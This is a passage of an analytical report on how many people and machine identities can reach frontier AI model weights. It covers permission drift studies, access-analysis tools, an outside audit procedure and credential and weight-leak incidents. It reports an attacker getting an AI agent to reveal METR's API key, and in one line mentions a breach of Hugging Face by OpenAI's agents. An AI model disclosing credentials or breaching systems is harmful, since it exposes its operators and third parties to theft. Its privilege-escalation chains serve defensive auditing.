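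Measures of excess permissions depend heavily on definitions, so a figure quoted without its definition could be wrong by a factor of ten. According to Cabra, nearly 9 percent of machine identities on AWS had more access than they used. A year earlier, Entro Security (2024) had announced that 97 percent of machine identities had excessive privileges. Customers are very unlikely to have removed most of the excess in one year, so Entro presumably changed its threshold or looked at a different population.

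Veza's data suggest that official labels miss much of the powerful access in companies' systems. BetaNews reports that companies labelled only 0.1 percent of users in their identity platforms as privileged, while 34 percent of all the permissions Veza tracked included the ability to delete data. The gap is wide, though the figures aren't directly comparable because one counts users and the other counts permissions. In a later edition, Veza (2025) found that 38 percent of accounts were dormant. A dormant account that can still read a checkpoint belongs in the identity inventory, and it may be easy to misuse because no one expects to see it in the logs or notices when it changes.

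### A year of permission changes in one company

All these figures describe permissions at one point in time or compare two points. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) followed the machine identities in one large Azure tenant (an organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud) over roughly a year, using about 100 snapshots of the roles each identity had.

In the first snapshot, about 11,000 machine identities had at least one permission. About 20,000 more, either new or reactivated, appeared later, for a total of about 31,000. An inventory from the first day would have included little more than a third of the identities Parisel eventually saw.

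But the newcomers seldom had new kinds of access. Parisel groups identities into "fibers" that have the same roles at the same levels of the tenant. Of about 12,000 newcomers with a long enough history to judge, 99.2 percent came to share a fiber with an identity from the first snapshot, nearly all of them as soon as they appeared. In this tenant, a list of permission profiles would therefore have stayed current much longer than a list of accounts, which went out of date quickly.

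Parisel's main concern is identities whose permissions rise and fall in a repeating pattern. Azure's Reader role lets an identity view resources, Contributor also lets it change them, and Owner also lets it give others access. Suppose a service account goes from Reader to Owner, then to Contributor, then back to Reader, and later repeats the cycle. An auditor who checks the account while it is a Reader will rate it as low-risk. Parisel argues that the auditor should rate it as an Owner, because it regularly holds that role.

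To find such patterns, Parisel draws a graph in which each point is a permission profile. An arrow leads from one profile to another if some identity moved from the first to the second between two consecutive snapshots. Profiles belong to the same "privilege circuit" if each can be reached from all the others by following arrows. Parisel calls a circuit an oscillator if every arrow in it has a partner in the opposite direction, and a ratchet if at least one arrow does not. The service account above follows a ratchet, since it goes up to Owner in one step but needs two steps to come back down.

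Most of the tenant was static. Parisel sorted the profiles into lineages, which are sets of profiles connected by past mergers, and 88.7 percent of the lineages contained a single profile at the end of the year. Parisel found persistent ratchets in two of the others. One had about 1,200 identities, of which 132 showed the pattern. The second had about 20, of which five followed identically shaped circuits. Parisel suspects these five have a common cause, such as a shared automation pipeline or provisioning template. Parisel also gives a figure of 15 for this lineage, but that appears to count the same five identities once for each of three settings.

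The number of identities the pattern affected was roughly 1 percent of the number in the first snapshot. A snapshot does not show which identities were affected.

The evidence that these ratchets last is weaker than it looks. Parisel stresses that the strongest ones recurred in 18 of 21 time windows and calls the windows independent, but they all end on the same date. The longer windows therefore contain the shorter ones, and a cycle that ran once shortly before that date could show up in many of them. The graph also pools the changes of every identity in a lineage, so by Parisel's definition, an account that has always been a Reader could be part of a circuit that includes Owner because other accounts moved between those roles.

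Parisel then tested whether a short history could predict which identities would show a persistent ratchet in the full data. In the larger lineage, 282 of 288 positive predictions were correct across the three settings. The predictions and the correct answers came from the same year of data, and Parisel says the method would probably do worse on new data. Parisel also notes that the study covers a single tenant and that nobody has tested whether the ratchets lead to security incidents.

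The study has a more basic limitation for model weights, because a profile records the level at which an identity has a role, such as a whole subscription (a large container for resources on Azure), but not which subscription. Two accounts with the same profile may therefore be able to read entirely different files. The study shows that permissions can come and go unnoticed, but not how often this happens with permission to read a particular file.

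### What a count taken on one day would miss

Suppose a developer has 40 service accounts that each get the right to read weights for one week in every four, ten accounts at a time. An inventory on any given day lists ten accounts, and a year's records list all 40. The developer has to compare the names across daily inventories to notice the rotation, because the total is always ten. Parisel describes a similar case, in which identities swap permission profiles while the set of profiles in use stays the same.

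A controller count works better than an inventory when rights are switched on and off, because it includes everyone who can switch them on, even while they are off. But some engineers may only be able to run programs under one of the 40 accounts. They can reach the weights in the weeks when that account has the right, but would be missing from a count made a week later, when the right is off.

A count over a whole year would show 40 accounts whether each had access for one week in four or all the time, so a developer would get no credit for replacing permanent permissions with temporary ones. Reporting the count on a single day as well would show the difference. With temporary permissions, the developer would report 10 accounts on the day and 40 over the year. With permanent ones, it would report 40 for both.

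Parisel's method doesn't cover just-in-time elevation, in which an identity gets higher rights for a short task. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe expiring access for staff, which is somewhat similar, so temporary access may be what a one-day count at these companies would miss most. Their approval records should make the missing access easy to count.

### Leaked credentials

Even a complete record of permissions doesn't show who has copies of the credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed passwords and keys, found 28.65 million of them in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, according to the blog AI Shield Daily (2026). That was 34 percent more than in 2024.

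Choda (2026) writes in *GitGuardian Report Identifies Non-Human Identity Sprawl as Primary Security Risk* that companies' internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain such credentials. Employees can see these internal repositories, though outsiders normally can't.

Searching the code won't find all the copies, either. Entro found 43 percent of exposed credentials elsewhere, including in pipeline logs, project management tools and messaging apps such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. If an engineer pastes a service account's key into a channel with 300 members, all 300 can act as that account until somebody revokes the key. An auditor who checked only the cloud's permissions would have no reason to look at who is in the channel.

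More than 2 percent of the active credentials in Entro's data were over ten years old. The median employee stays 3.9 years, according to Cabra, so some of those credentials have probably outlasted several generations of the staff who handled them, and former employees could still have copies.

GitGuardian's total covers everyone who publishes code on GitHub, so it doesn't give a rate for AI developers. It also doesn't show how many of the keys still worked or what they gave access to. A leaked key from an AI company might only allow inference. But the scans do show that engineers very often put credentials where other people can find them. A developer that still uses static keys for its weights would need good evidence that its own staff behave differently.

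### From accounts to people, and from ordinary companies to AI developers

The ratio of machine identities to employees does not show how many people can reach a frontier model's weights. At Palo Alto Networks' ratio of 109 to 1, a developer with 2,000 employees would have 218,000 machine identities. The ratio would be the same whether five of them or 5,000 could read the weights. Even if only five could, the number of people who control them might be six or 600, since engineers can each control many accounts and can also share them.

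A high ratio can even be a sign of tighter control, because giving each job its own account raises the ratio.

The useful ratio would compare the number of people who control a weight-reading identity with the number who have named access. None of these publishers reports it, and few managers could supply it in a survey, because tracing who controls each identity takes much more work than counting accounts.

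Ordinary companies may also be a poor guide to AI developers. Most of a company's machine identities probably belong to payroll, email, sales and similar software and have nothing to do with its most valuable files. A frontier developer has only a few weight stores and a strong reason to isolate them. If it keeps them in a separate cloud account with few identities and no outside administrators, Entro's 5.5 percent could greatly overstate the share of machine identities in that account that have such power.

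There are reasons to expect the opposite, though. AI research involves many short jobs, constantly changing code, and researchers who need new permissions at short notice. AI developers also make heavy use of AI agents, which may add machine identities faster than in other companies. The surveys can't show which effect is stronger. Palo Alto Networks had 454 respondents from the technology sector but doesn't report AI developers separately. CyberArk's *2025 State of Machine Identity Security Report* (2025) reports that most respondents thought the threat of AI model theft made machine identity more important, but this opinion isn't a measurement of access.

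The habits behind these numbers seem more likely to carry over to AI developers than the numbers themselves. Companies define privilege in terms of people, leave permissions in place when they are no longer needed, and paste keys into chat channels because this saves time. Engineers at an AI developer are also short of time. OpenAI's cut in standing privileges suggests that permissions had built up there too.

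## Tests and tools that reveal who can reach a resource

A developer can use software to work out who has access to its weights from the rules in its own systems, so it doesn't have to estimate this from surveys of other companies. Some tools translate the rules into logical formulas and solve them, while others build a graph of accounts and search it for chains of control. The solvers are very accurate about who may open a file directly, but their output is closer to a list of identities than a count of the people who control them. Finding those people takes a graph search, and there is less evidence on how well that works.

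### Solving the access rules

AWS may consult several policies before it allows one request, so a storage bucket's policy may not be enough to show who can read the bucket. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace, in account 111, that tries to read a bucket called Photo, in account 222. The bucket's policy admits account 111 without mentioning Ace, and a separate policy on Ace permits it to read the bucket. AWS allows the request because both policies exist, and would refuse it if either were missing. Searching the bucket's policy for Ace's name would therefore miss Ace's access.

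Barnett and colleagues work at Amazon and built a tool for such combinations. It works as follows:

1. The input is a set of policies, including those on identities, those on resources and those that apply to a whole organisation.
2. An older Amazon tool, Zelkova, turns each policy into a formula about who is asking, what they want to do and which resource they want to use. A request satisfies the formula if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does.
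3. The new tool joins the formulas in the same way as AWS's own authorisation engine combines policies.
4. A solver, which is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, either finds a request that AWS would allow or proves that there is none.

If no policy explicitly denies Ace's request, the joined formula is

access = I(Ace) ∧ [R(Ace) ∨ R(111)],

where I stands for Ace's own policy and R for the bucket's. R(Ace) is false because the bucket's policy doesn't name Ace, but R(111) and I(Ace) are true, so Ace gets in.

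The output can be a yes or no, or a list. One of Amazon's security tools uses the solver to find every identity that AWS policies allow to reach certain highly sensitive customer data. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues point out in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that trying requests one at a time would be infeasible, since there are a trillion possible AWS account numbers alone.

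AWS customers can get a similar list from IAM Access Analyzer. In June 2025, AWS added an analysis of access from inside the customer's organisation (AWS, 2025). The customer selects storage buckets or databases, and a daily check lists every user and role in the organisation that can access them. For a bucket of checkpoints, this list is most of an identity inventory. The launch announcement doesn't mention AWS's key management service, so if the weights are encrypted, the developer may have to check separately who can obtain the key. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analysis is unavailable to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles, a limit that a developer could exceed by giving every job its own role.

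The list leaves out most of the people who could act through the identities on it. It would include the role that Alice can pass to a job, but not Alice. Because the solver reads only AWS policies, it can't identify who can merge code on GitHub, who has a copied key or who can log in to a machine. If employees assume a role through the company's login system, the list includes the role but not the employees.

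Access from outside the organisation is even harder to trace to people. If a developer shares weights with a partner's AWS account, Access Analyzer reports the account but has no information about the users and roles in it, partly to protect the other customer's privacy. The partner would have to count them. The external analysis also omits AWS's own service identities. When it can't fully determine whether a policy grants outside access, it reports access anyway, because AWS prefers false alarms to missed access.

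Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer covers fewer of the rules. Google Cloud says it reads only "allow" policies, so it lists people as having access even if a "deny" policy blocks them. It also ignores Kubernetes permissions and the older access lists that customers can attach to storage, so it can leave out people who have access.

Policy Analyzer has an optional setting that would identify Alice. For each service account in the results, it looks up who can request a token for the account or attach it to a machine. The setting is off by default and missing from the web console, and Google Cloud describes it as very resource-intensive. If it finds another service account, the auditor may need to run the search again for that account.

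An auditor can also get an incomplete list by overlooking the tool's limits or the scope of a search. Policy Analyzer expands a group into at most 1,000 members. A search of only one project ignores policies on the folders and organisation above it, so it misses administrators who got their rights there. Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies* says that searches in the web console stop after one minute and show partial results, with a banner warning that they are incomplete. An auditor who exported the names without the banner could easily mistake them for a full list.

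### Searching for chains of control

A graph tool starts from one identity and looks for everything it could gain by using its permissions. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, a paper that they have since revised, describe one for AWS:

1. The input is a list of users, groups, services and roles, with their permissions and the links between them. The auditor also chooses a starting identity and a target permission, such as the right to read a bucket.
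2. The tool draws an arrow from one identity to another wherever permissions could pass between them. An arrow is on if they already do, as from a group to its members, and off if somebody would have to act first.
3. It copies permissions along every arrow that is on, until nothing changes.
4. It checks whether the starting identity now has a permission that can turn on another arrow. If so, it turns that arrow on and returns to step 3.
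5. If the starting identity obtains the target permission, the tool outputs the chain of steps.

The example in the paper follows the 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One. The attacker controlled a virtual machine whose role couldn't read the data but could assume a second role that could. The arrow from the second role to the machine is off until step 4, when the tool finds the permission to assume that role and turns the arrow on. The machine then gets the right to read the data.

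Step 4 requires knowing which permissions can turn on an arrow. Hu and Khurshid's team reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand and found 219 combinations of identity types in which permissions can pass from one identity to another. The operations that allow this include adding a user to a group, creating an access key for someone else and replacing a function's code.

To get a controller count, an auditor would run the search once for each identity, with the right to read the weights as the target. In the paper's largest real configuration, which has 251 identities, each search took up to 40 seconds, so a full count would take less than three hours.

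This tool also reads only AWS's rules. It can find an engineer who has AWS permission to replace a program's code, but not one who merges code on GitHub and lets a pipeline replace the program, because the chain it traces ends at the pipeline's role. In the invented company from the worked count, the tool would have missed 45 of the 131 controllers, about a third, because their only route was through the pipeline.

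BloodHound, a commercial tool from the security company SpecterOps, combines several systems in one graph. It added AWS in July 2026 and already included GitHub and the login systems Okta and Microsoft Entra, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026). Its GitHub collector uses read-only permissions to gather users, teams, login identities, repositories, branch rules and pipeline definitions.

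BloodHound then uses write permissions, branch rules and rights to bypass those rules to calculate who can actually change each branch. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) warns that branch rules can look correct and still give people more control than the company intended. SpecterOps also documents another kind of arrow, from a repository to any AWS or Azure identity that its pipelines can assume. With the branch calculations and these arrows, a search can follow a chain from an engineer through a branch and a pipeline to the role that reads a bucket.

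SpecterOps' *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft* (2026) reports that the company helped a client find a chain of access through which any employee with an Okta account could take over critical repositories and the highly privileged AWS roles used by the client's pipelines. If one of those roles could have read model weights, everyone with an Okta account there would have counted among its controllers. This is a single case from the company that sells the tool, and it includes no figures on how many such chains BloodHound misses. A frontier developer may also launch training jobs with its own software, which a commercial product would not cover until someone added it to the graph.

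### How many known routes the tools find

Hu and Khurshid compared their tool with three others on 533 AWS configurations, each containing a known way for an identity to gain a permission it wasn't meant to have. A language model generated 500 of the configurations from documented attack methods, and the researchers checked each of these by hand. Another 31 came from a public set of very small examples, and the last two came from real companies through a cloud security start-up. Both of the company configurations contained a chain of at least five steps. The table shows the share of cases that each tool missed.

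| Tool | 500 generated cases | 31 public cases | 2 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for fixed patterns (Pacu has 21), so they tend to miss long chains of users and roles. PMapper follows these chains but, according to Hu and Khurshid, ignores three of the five ways to gain permissions, including running code under another identity. It still found 88 percent of the generated cases, more than the two tools with broader coverage. Either few of the cases depended on those three ways, or the paper understates PMapper's coverage.

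TAC's perfect score doesn't show that it can find every route, because the same team built the tool and checked the cases, using AWS's documentation and published attacks for both. A route missing from those sources would be missing from both the tool and the test. The two real configurations are a more independent test, but a tool that misses half of all real cases would still have a one-in-four chance of finding both.

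The test couldn't measure false alarms, because every configuration contained a genuine escalation. Hu and Khurshid argue that none of the four tools can raise a false alarm, since each reports an escalation only with a chain of documented actions whose conditions the configuration satisfies. Their argument is reasonable if the tool interprets every condition correctly, but nobody checked it on safe configurations. False alarms matter as much as misses when counting controllers, because one wrong arrow to a group of 200 engineers would add 200 people to the count.

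A tool's miss rate also doesn't determine how many people it fails to count. A person with three routes to the weights is counted if the tool detects any one of them, but missing a single route shared by a whole department could leave hundreds of people out.

The evidence is better on the narrower question of whether AWS would allow a particular request. Barnett and colleagues compared their solver with the real authorisation engine on about 1,500 test cases, which combined policies that allowed, explicitly denied or didn't mention a request. The two agreed on every case. However, the tests covered how policies combine and assumed that Zelkova interpreted each individual policy correctly.

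The team also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, but the program missed two unusual cases. AWS has since improved the documentation. An auditor who carefully followed the earlier version could have made the same two mistakes, which is a reason to use a solver.

The 2022 talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified version of Zelkova and argues that Zelkova's formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this kind of problem. That may well be true for counting controllers, because a mistake about an unusual combination of policies might add or remove a few accounts, while forgetting to include GitHub could leave out most of the engineering staff.

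### How an outsider could check a stated number

Suppose a developer announces that 14 people can reach its weights, and an outside reviewer wants to check the claim. The table gives a four-step procedure for this and lists what each step would reveal to the reviewer that the developer would rather keep secret.

| Step | Catches | Misses | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export permissions from the cloud, code and login systems | Unlisted people and accounts with formal rights | Copied keys, and systems left out of the export | Weak points in the developer's security |
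| List every identity that read the weights in a set period | Accounts missing from the inventory | Rights that nobody used | Timing and number of unreleased models |
| Trace each identity to its controllers | People who act through service accounts | People who can misuse a program without changing it | Names of staff whom a spy might approach |
| Ask unlisted staff to try to read a test file | Routes that the tools don't know about | Routes that the staff don't think of | A working way to reach the weights |

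Some companies outside AI already do parts of this. SpecterOps' client let an outside firm search its permissions for chains. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a solver that helps employees of Stedi, a software company, prove that none of the company's own accounts can reach customer data. An AI developer could similarly try to prove that no identity outside a given list can read the weights.

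The reviewer should export the permissions or watch somebody export them, since a developer could otherwise leave out an inconvenient account. The exports should include the login system's records linking each employee to their cloud and GitHub accounts. Without those records, the reviewer would count one engineer as three people or miss a chain of access that passes from one system to another.

A complete export would be very useful to an attacker. The simplest protection is for the reviewer to work on the developer's premises and leave with only the totals. Hu and Khurshid offer another in a second version of their tool, for customers who won't share their full configuration. The customer discloses some identities under anonymous labels. The tool asks whether a particular identity has a particular permission, and the customer can say yes, say no or refuse to answer. The tool chooses each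 question based on the previous answers.

This version missed 57 percent of the generated cases when limited to 10 questions and 27 percent when limited to 100, about as many as Cloudsplaining missed with full access. It found both real cases within 60 questions. But the simulated customer answered truthfully and did not choose refusals to hide a problem. A developer that wanted to protect its figure of 14 could refuse to answer the questions that would disprove it.

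Suppose a developer says that fourteen people can reach the weights, but discloses only part of its access configuration. Finding one chain of permissions that gives a fifteenth person access would prove the number wrong, but finding no such chain would prove little if much of the configuration is hidden, even if the developer is honest.

**Reading the access logs.** The second step works only if the developer logged every read of the weights throughout the period. The reviewer compares the identities in the log with those in the exported permissions. If an account read a checkpoint but isn't in the inventory, either its rights have since been removed or the inventory is wrong. The policy tools can't do this check because, as Parisel observes, they work from the permissions in force at one moment.

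Logs can't replace the exported permissions, though. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a paper about excess permissions in cloud applications, notes that methods based on request logs miss any code that didn't run. For example, a recovery job that reloads old checkpoints after a crash wouldn't appear in the log of a month without one. The logs should therefore cover at least one full cycle from training to release. Permissions that appear in the export but never in the log are good candidates for removal. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes a service that identifies permissions a role hasn't used within a chosen window.

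The developer could replace the names of checkpoints and accounts with codes to hide which models it is training. It would have to use the same code for an account in every system, or the reviewer couldn't match the records.

To find the people who control these identities, the reviewer then applies the closure definition to the combined records, starting with the identities found in both earlier steps. A graph tool can automate much of this, but somebody still has to read the programs that run under these identities to see what they return to their users. The reviewer also has to ask about emergency accounts, job launchers that staff wrote themselves, and partners' staff. This is probably the most expensive step. The resulting list would show an attacker whom to bribe or blackmail, so the reviewer should publish only the number of people on it and leave the names with the developer.

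**Trying to read a test file.** In the last step, the developer stores a harmless file containing a secret marker under the same access rules and encryption key as the weights. Employees who aren't on the list get written permission to try to retrieve the marker by any route their normal work gives them. They act alone, and if a colleague approves a harmful change without reading it, the reviewer records that separately. Some routes involve changing production code, so security staff may need to stop an attempt just before the change goes live and judge whether it would have worked.

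The test file must have exactly the same access rules as the weights. If a policy covers everything in a folder, the file can go into that folder. If policies name individual checkpoints, somebody has to add the test file to each policy, and missing one would make the weights look safer than they are.

Even a small sample would expose a badly wrong number. Suppose N unlisted employees include k who can reach the file, and the reviewer picks n employees at random. If everyone who can reach it succeeds, then

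chance of at least one success = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Say that the company in the worked count has 1,000 unlisted employees, including the 117 controllers whom its headcount leaves out. A sample of 25 would then include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. If only five unlisted people could reach the file, even a sample of 60 would include one only about 27 percent of the time. And if all 60 failed, there could still be as many as 47 people who would have succeeded, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

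The test is weaker than it appears from these figures, because an employee who spends an afternoon on it may miss a route that a determined thief would find in a month. The reviewer can partly make up for this by drawing more of the sample from the teams that run the pipelines and clusters, and by giving them more time. The reviewer should pick the names from the payroll and the contractors' lists, because a developer that chose the participants could send people who are unlikely to find a route, such as sales staff.

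## Incidents involving machine credentials and leaked weights

A test with willing employees can show that a route to the weights exists, but not whether thieves use similar routes. Past incidents provide limited evidence of whether they do. Intruders have repeatedly broken into AI companies and their suppliers using credentials that belonged to software, but no public report describes them taking a frontier model's weights that way. Weights have also leaked, but in the two best-known cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders.

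Most of these cases didn't involve weights, so "headcount" here means a list of the people with named access to whatever the attacker reached. Outside attackers wouldn't be on such a list, so a fairer question is whether it would have included the people whose access they took over.

### A download link with too many rights

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub for downloading some image-recognition models from Azure storage. The link contained a shared access signature, a token that gives whoever has it certain rights over stored files. The researchers presumably meant to share only the models, but the token covered the whole storage account. The security company Wiz noticed this in June 2023 and told Microsoft, which revoked the token two days later. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords,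 keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

Anyone with a storage account's key can create such a token without registering it with Azure, so an auditor could not have found this one on any Azure list. An identity inventory might have included the storage account's key but not the token. A headcount of people with access would have included the staff who managed the storage, but for almost three years anyone who found the GitHub page could read and change the files. Wiz warned that an attacker could have added malicious code to the models, which other people would then have downloaded and run.

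Microsoft said the link hadn't exposed any customer data. The models were meant for the public, and neither company reported a theft of private weights. But a research team that often shares large files could easily make the same mistake with a private checkpoint.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, began with another project's service account. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the hacking group TeamPCP used an account named aqua-bot on 19 March to release a malicious version of Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline.

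*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how this exposed LiteLLM's publishing keys. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, which held the keys for releasing new versions as static credentials. LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use, so the pipeline ran the poisoned one, which could read the keys. On 24 March, the attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes.

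A list of people allowed to publish LiteLLM would have named its maintainers but nobody who worked on Trivy, although any of them who could release a new version of Trivy could have taken LiteLLM's keys. A controller count would have included these people, because they could change what LiteLLM's pipeline ran. This is the clearest example here of a headcount missing people who can act through software. It also shows how much work a full controller count would take, since LiteLLM would have had to find out who controlled another project's service account.

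According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were built to collect cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and other secrets. Developers typically download the library millions of times a day, so 40 minutes was long enough to reach many of them. Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

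The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the claim. After finishing its investigation in June, Mercor (2026) reported that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customer information was also very limited, because many customers use their own platforms for the work. Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate the breach, and Mercor had a reason to minimize it. Neither mentioned model weights. Four terabytes could hold a frontier model, but a supplier of training data would have little reason to store its customers' models.

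The same malware might have reached weights at an AI developer, more likely through an evaluation job than through a program that loads weights. LiteLLM sends prompts to models that run elsewhere, so a program that loads weights would seldom need it. If the evaluation job's service account could also read checkpoints, malware that collected cloud credentials might have obtained a token that allowed it to read them.

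LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments for different steps, and began replacing its static keys with short-lived credentials. Even so, on 21 October the pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, whereas in March the attacker had bypassed the pipeline. LiteLLM (2026) reports that the attacker had to defeat several independent controls in October. A customer who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid.

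### A pipeline's own identity

Short-lived tokens had already failed to prevent an attack in May. TanStack, a popular collection of tools for building websites, published its packages through a GitHub pipeline that proved its identity with such a token instead of a static key. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker used this identity on 11 May to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. The attacker didn't have to alter the publishing workflow.

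Uploading a few small malicious packages takes far less time than copying a terabyte of weights. The code then runs wherever somebody installs it, and can keep running after the token used to upload it expires. Short expiry times therefore protect a large checkpoint from direct copying better than they protect the programs that read it.

Two of the affected companies were AI developers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got onto two employees' devices, reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could use, and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories contained certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so OpenAI replaced them as a precaution and told Mac users to update their OpenAI apps. The company had been introducing settings that would have blocked the malicious package, but these two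 devices didn't have them yet.

A headcount for those repositories would have included both employees whose access the attacker used. But it wouldn't have included TanStack's maintainers, who could also have sent malicious code to those devices. OpenAI found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no evidence of harm to its production systems or intellectual property. It doesn't mention weights separately, though it presumably regards them as intellectual property. The certificates were for customer apps, and nothing suggests that they could have been used to approve a program that reads weights.

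The other developer was the French company Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to a developer's device and reported no effect on its global infrastructure, although the attack had led to malicious versions of Mistral's packages. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, TeamPCP offered to sell 450 of the company's code repositories for about $25,000. The repositories contained about five gigabytes of code, some of it for training and delivering models. Mistral confirmed a breach but did not confirm which data it involved.

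Five gigabytes is far too little to hold a frontier model's weights. The code could still help someone obtain them, because training and delivery code often shows which programs load a model and which accounts they use.

### Using a model without taking its weights

Some intruders only want to use a model. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal server that contained METR's key for publicly available models. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently turned this check off. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal the key, and used it for three weeks. The attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day, which the model's developer had given to METR for free.

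METR took so long to notice partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many misleading error messages. Some people couldn't see on its usage dashboard the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding a rate limit. Nobody received a bill, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data or credentials. METR separates keys for public models from keys for unreleased models or models without safeguards, and found no sign that the attacker had obtained any keys from the second group. A headcount of people with sensitive access would correctly have left out this researcher. The incident was expensive, but the stolen key could not have given anyone access to model weights.

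The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was more worrying, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model over its ability to find unknown security flaws. The security company Halborn (2026) links the incident to the breach at Mercor. It reports that the stolen data included Anthropic's naming conventions, which outsiders used to work out how to reach the model. Knowing a model's name shouldn't normally be enough to use it, so they presumably also had a working credential or found a gap in the access checks. Halborn's account is second-hand and better evidence might change it, but it is compatible with Mercor's claim that little customer information was involved, since a naming convention is only a few lines long.

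These users got answers from Mythos, which is different from getting a copy of its weights. A developer can usually stop such use by cutting off the account or key, as happened with METR's, but it can't stop a thief who has copied the weights from using them. Reports of "unauthorised access" to a model often don't distinguish between the two, and a tally that mixed them would be little help in working out who can read weights.

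### Leaks by people with authorised copies

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta said that some people had tried to bypass its approval process, but it didn't publicly identify the source of the leak. The most likely source is an approved researcher, because Meta had just distributed copies and didn't report a break-in. The leaker could also have obtained a copy under false pretences.

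The evidence about the Mistral leak is better. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The employee had leaked a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. A model with Miqu's 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but about 35 gigabytes at four bits. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief may need much less than the full file.

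Both leaks are evidence for counting the people with access to the weights. In each case, somebody who had the file, or could get it, decided to share it, so nobody needed to misuse a service account. A perfect inventory of Meta's or Mistral's machine identities would not have prevented this, though better vetting or a stricter contract might have.

But the usual headcount would have failed too, because a list of Mistral employees wouldn't have included the customer's employee, and a list of Meta employees wouldn't have included the outside researchers. The developers would have needed to count the people at every organisation that had a copy, which is hard to check from outside. A frontier developer that doesn't distribute its weights avoids most of this problem, but it still has to count the people at any cloud partner that stores them.

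At least one leak doesn't fit this pattern. In October 2022, NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing and making images, announced that intruders had broken into its code repositories. Its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks. So intruders have taken private weights before, though this model was only a few gigabytes and much easier to copy than a frontier model.

### The cases side by side

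| Case | Identity or copy used | Who could use it | Would a headcount have listed them? | What was reached or exposed | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Storage token in a public link | Anyone with the link | Only the staff who managed the storage | 38 terabytes of private data | No known theft |
| LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Static publishing keys | LiteLLM's maintainers and people who could change Trivy | Only LiteLLM's maintainers | Credentials at many companies, and some of Mercor's data | None reported |
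| TanStack, May 2026 | The pipeline's short-lived token | TanStack's maintainers and an attacker who exploited the pipeline | Only the maintainers | Some OpenAI credentials, and Mistral's packages | None reported |
| METR, March 2026 | Key for public models | The researcher and anyone who found the server | Only the researcher | Public models | No |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Answers from a restricted model | None reported |
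| NovelAI, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Code repositories | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher's copy | Approved researchers | Not if it covered only Meta's staff | The weights | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's copy | Some of the customer's staff | Not if it covered only Mistral's staff | The weights | Yes |

Credentials also played a part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

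In the first four cases, a headcount would have counted some people correctly but missed others. A controller count would not necessarily have prevented the attacks. It would have helped most at LiteLLM, because tracing who could change each step of the pipeline would have exposed the risk from Trivy. At METR, the main problem was a login check that didn't work, and a list of people with permission to use the server would probably have looked fine.

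The eight cases are not all independent. TeamPCP carried out both the LiteLLM and the TanStack attacks, and if Halborn is right, the LiteLLM attack led to the unauthorised use of Mythos. Three of the eight cases would then trace back to one group that prefers to attack software pipelines. If that group had preferred to bribe employees, the table would show a different mix of attack methods.

### Why the public record is a poor sample

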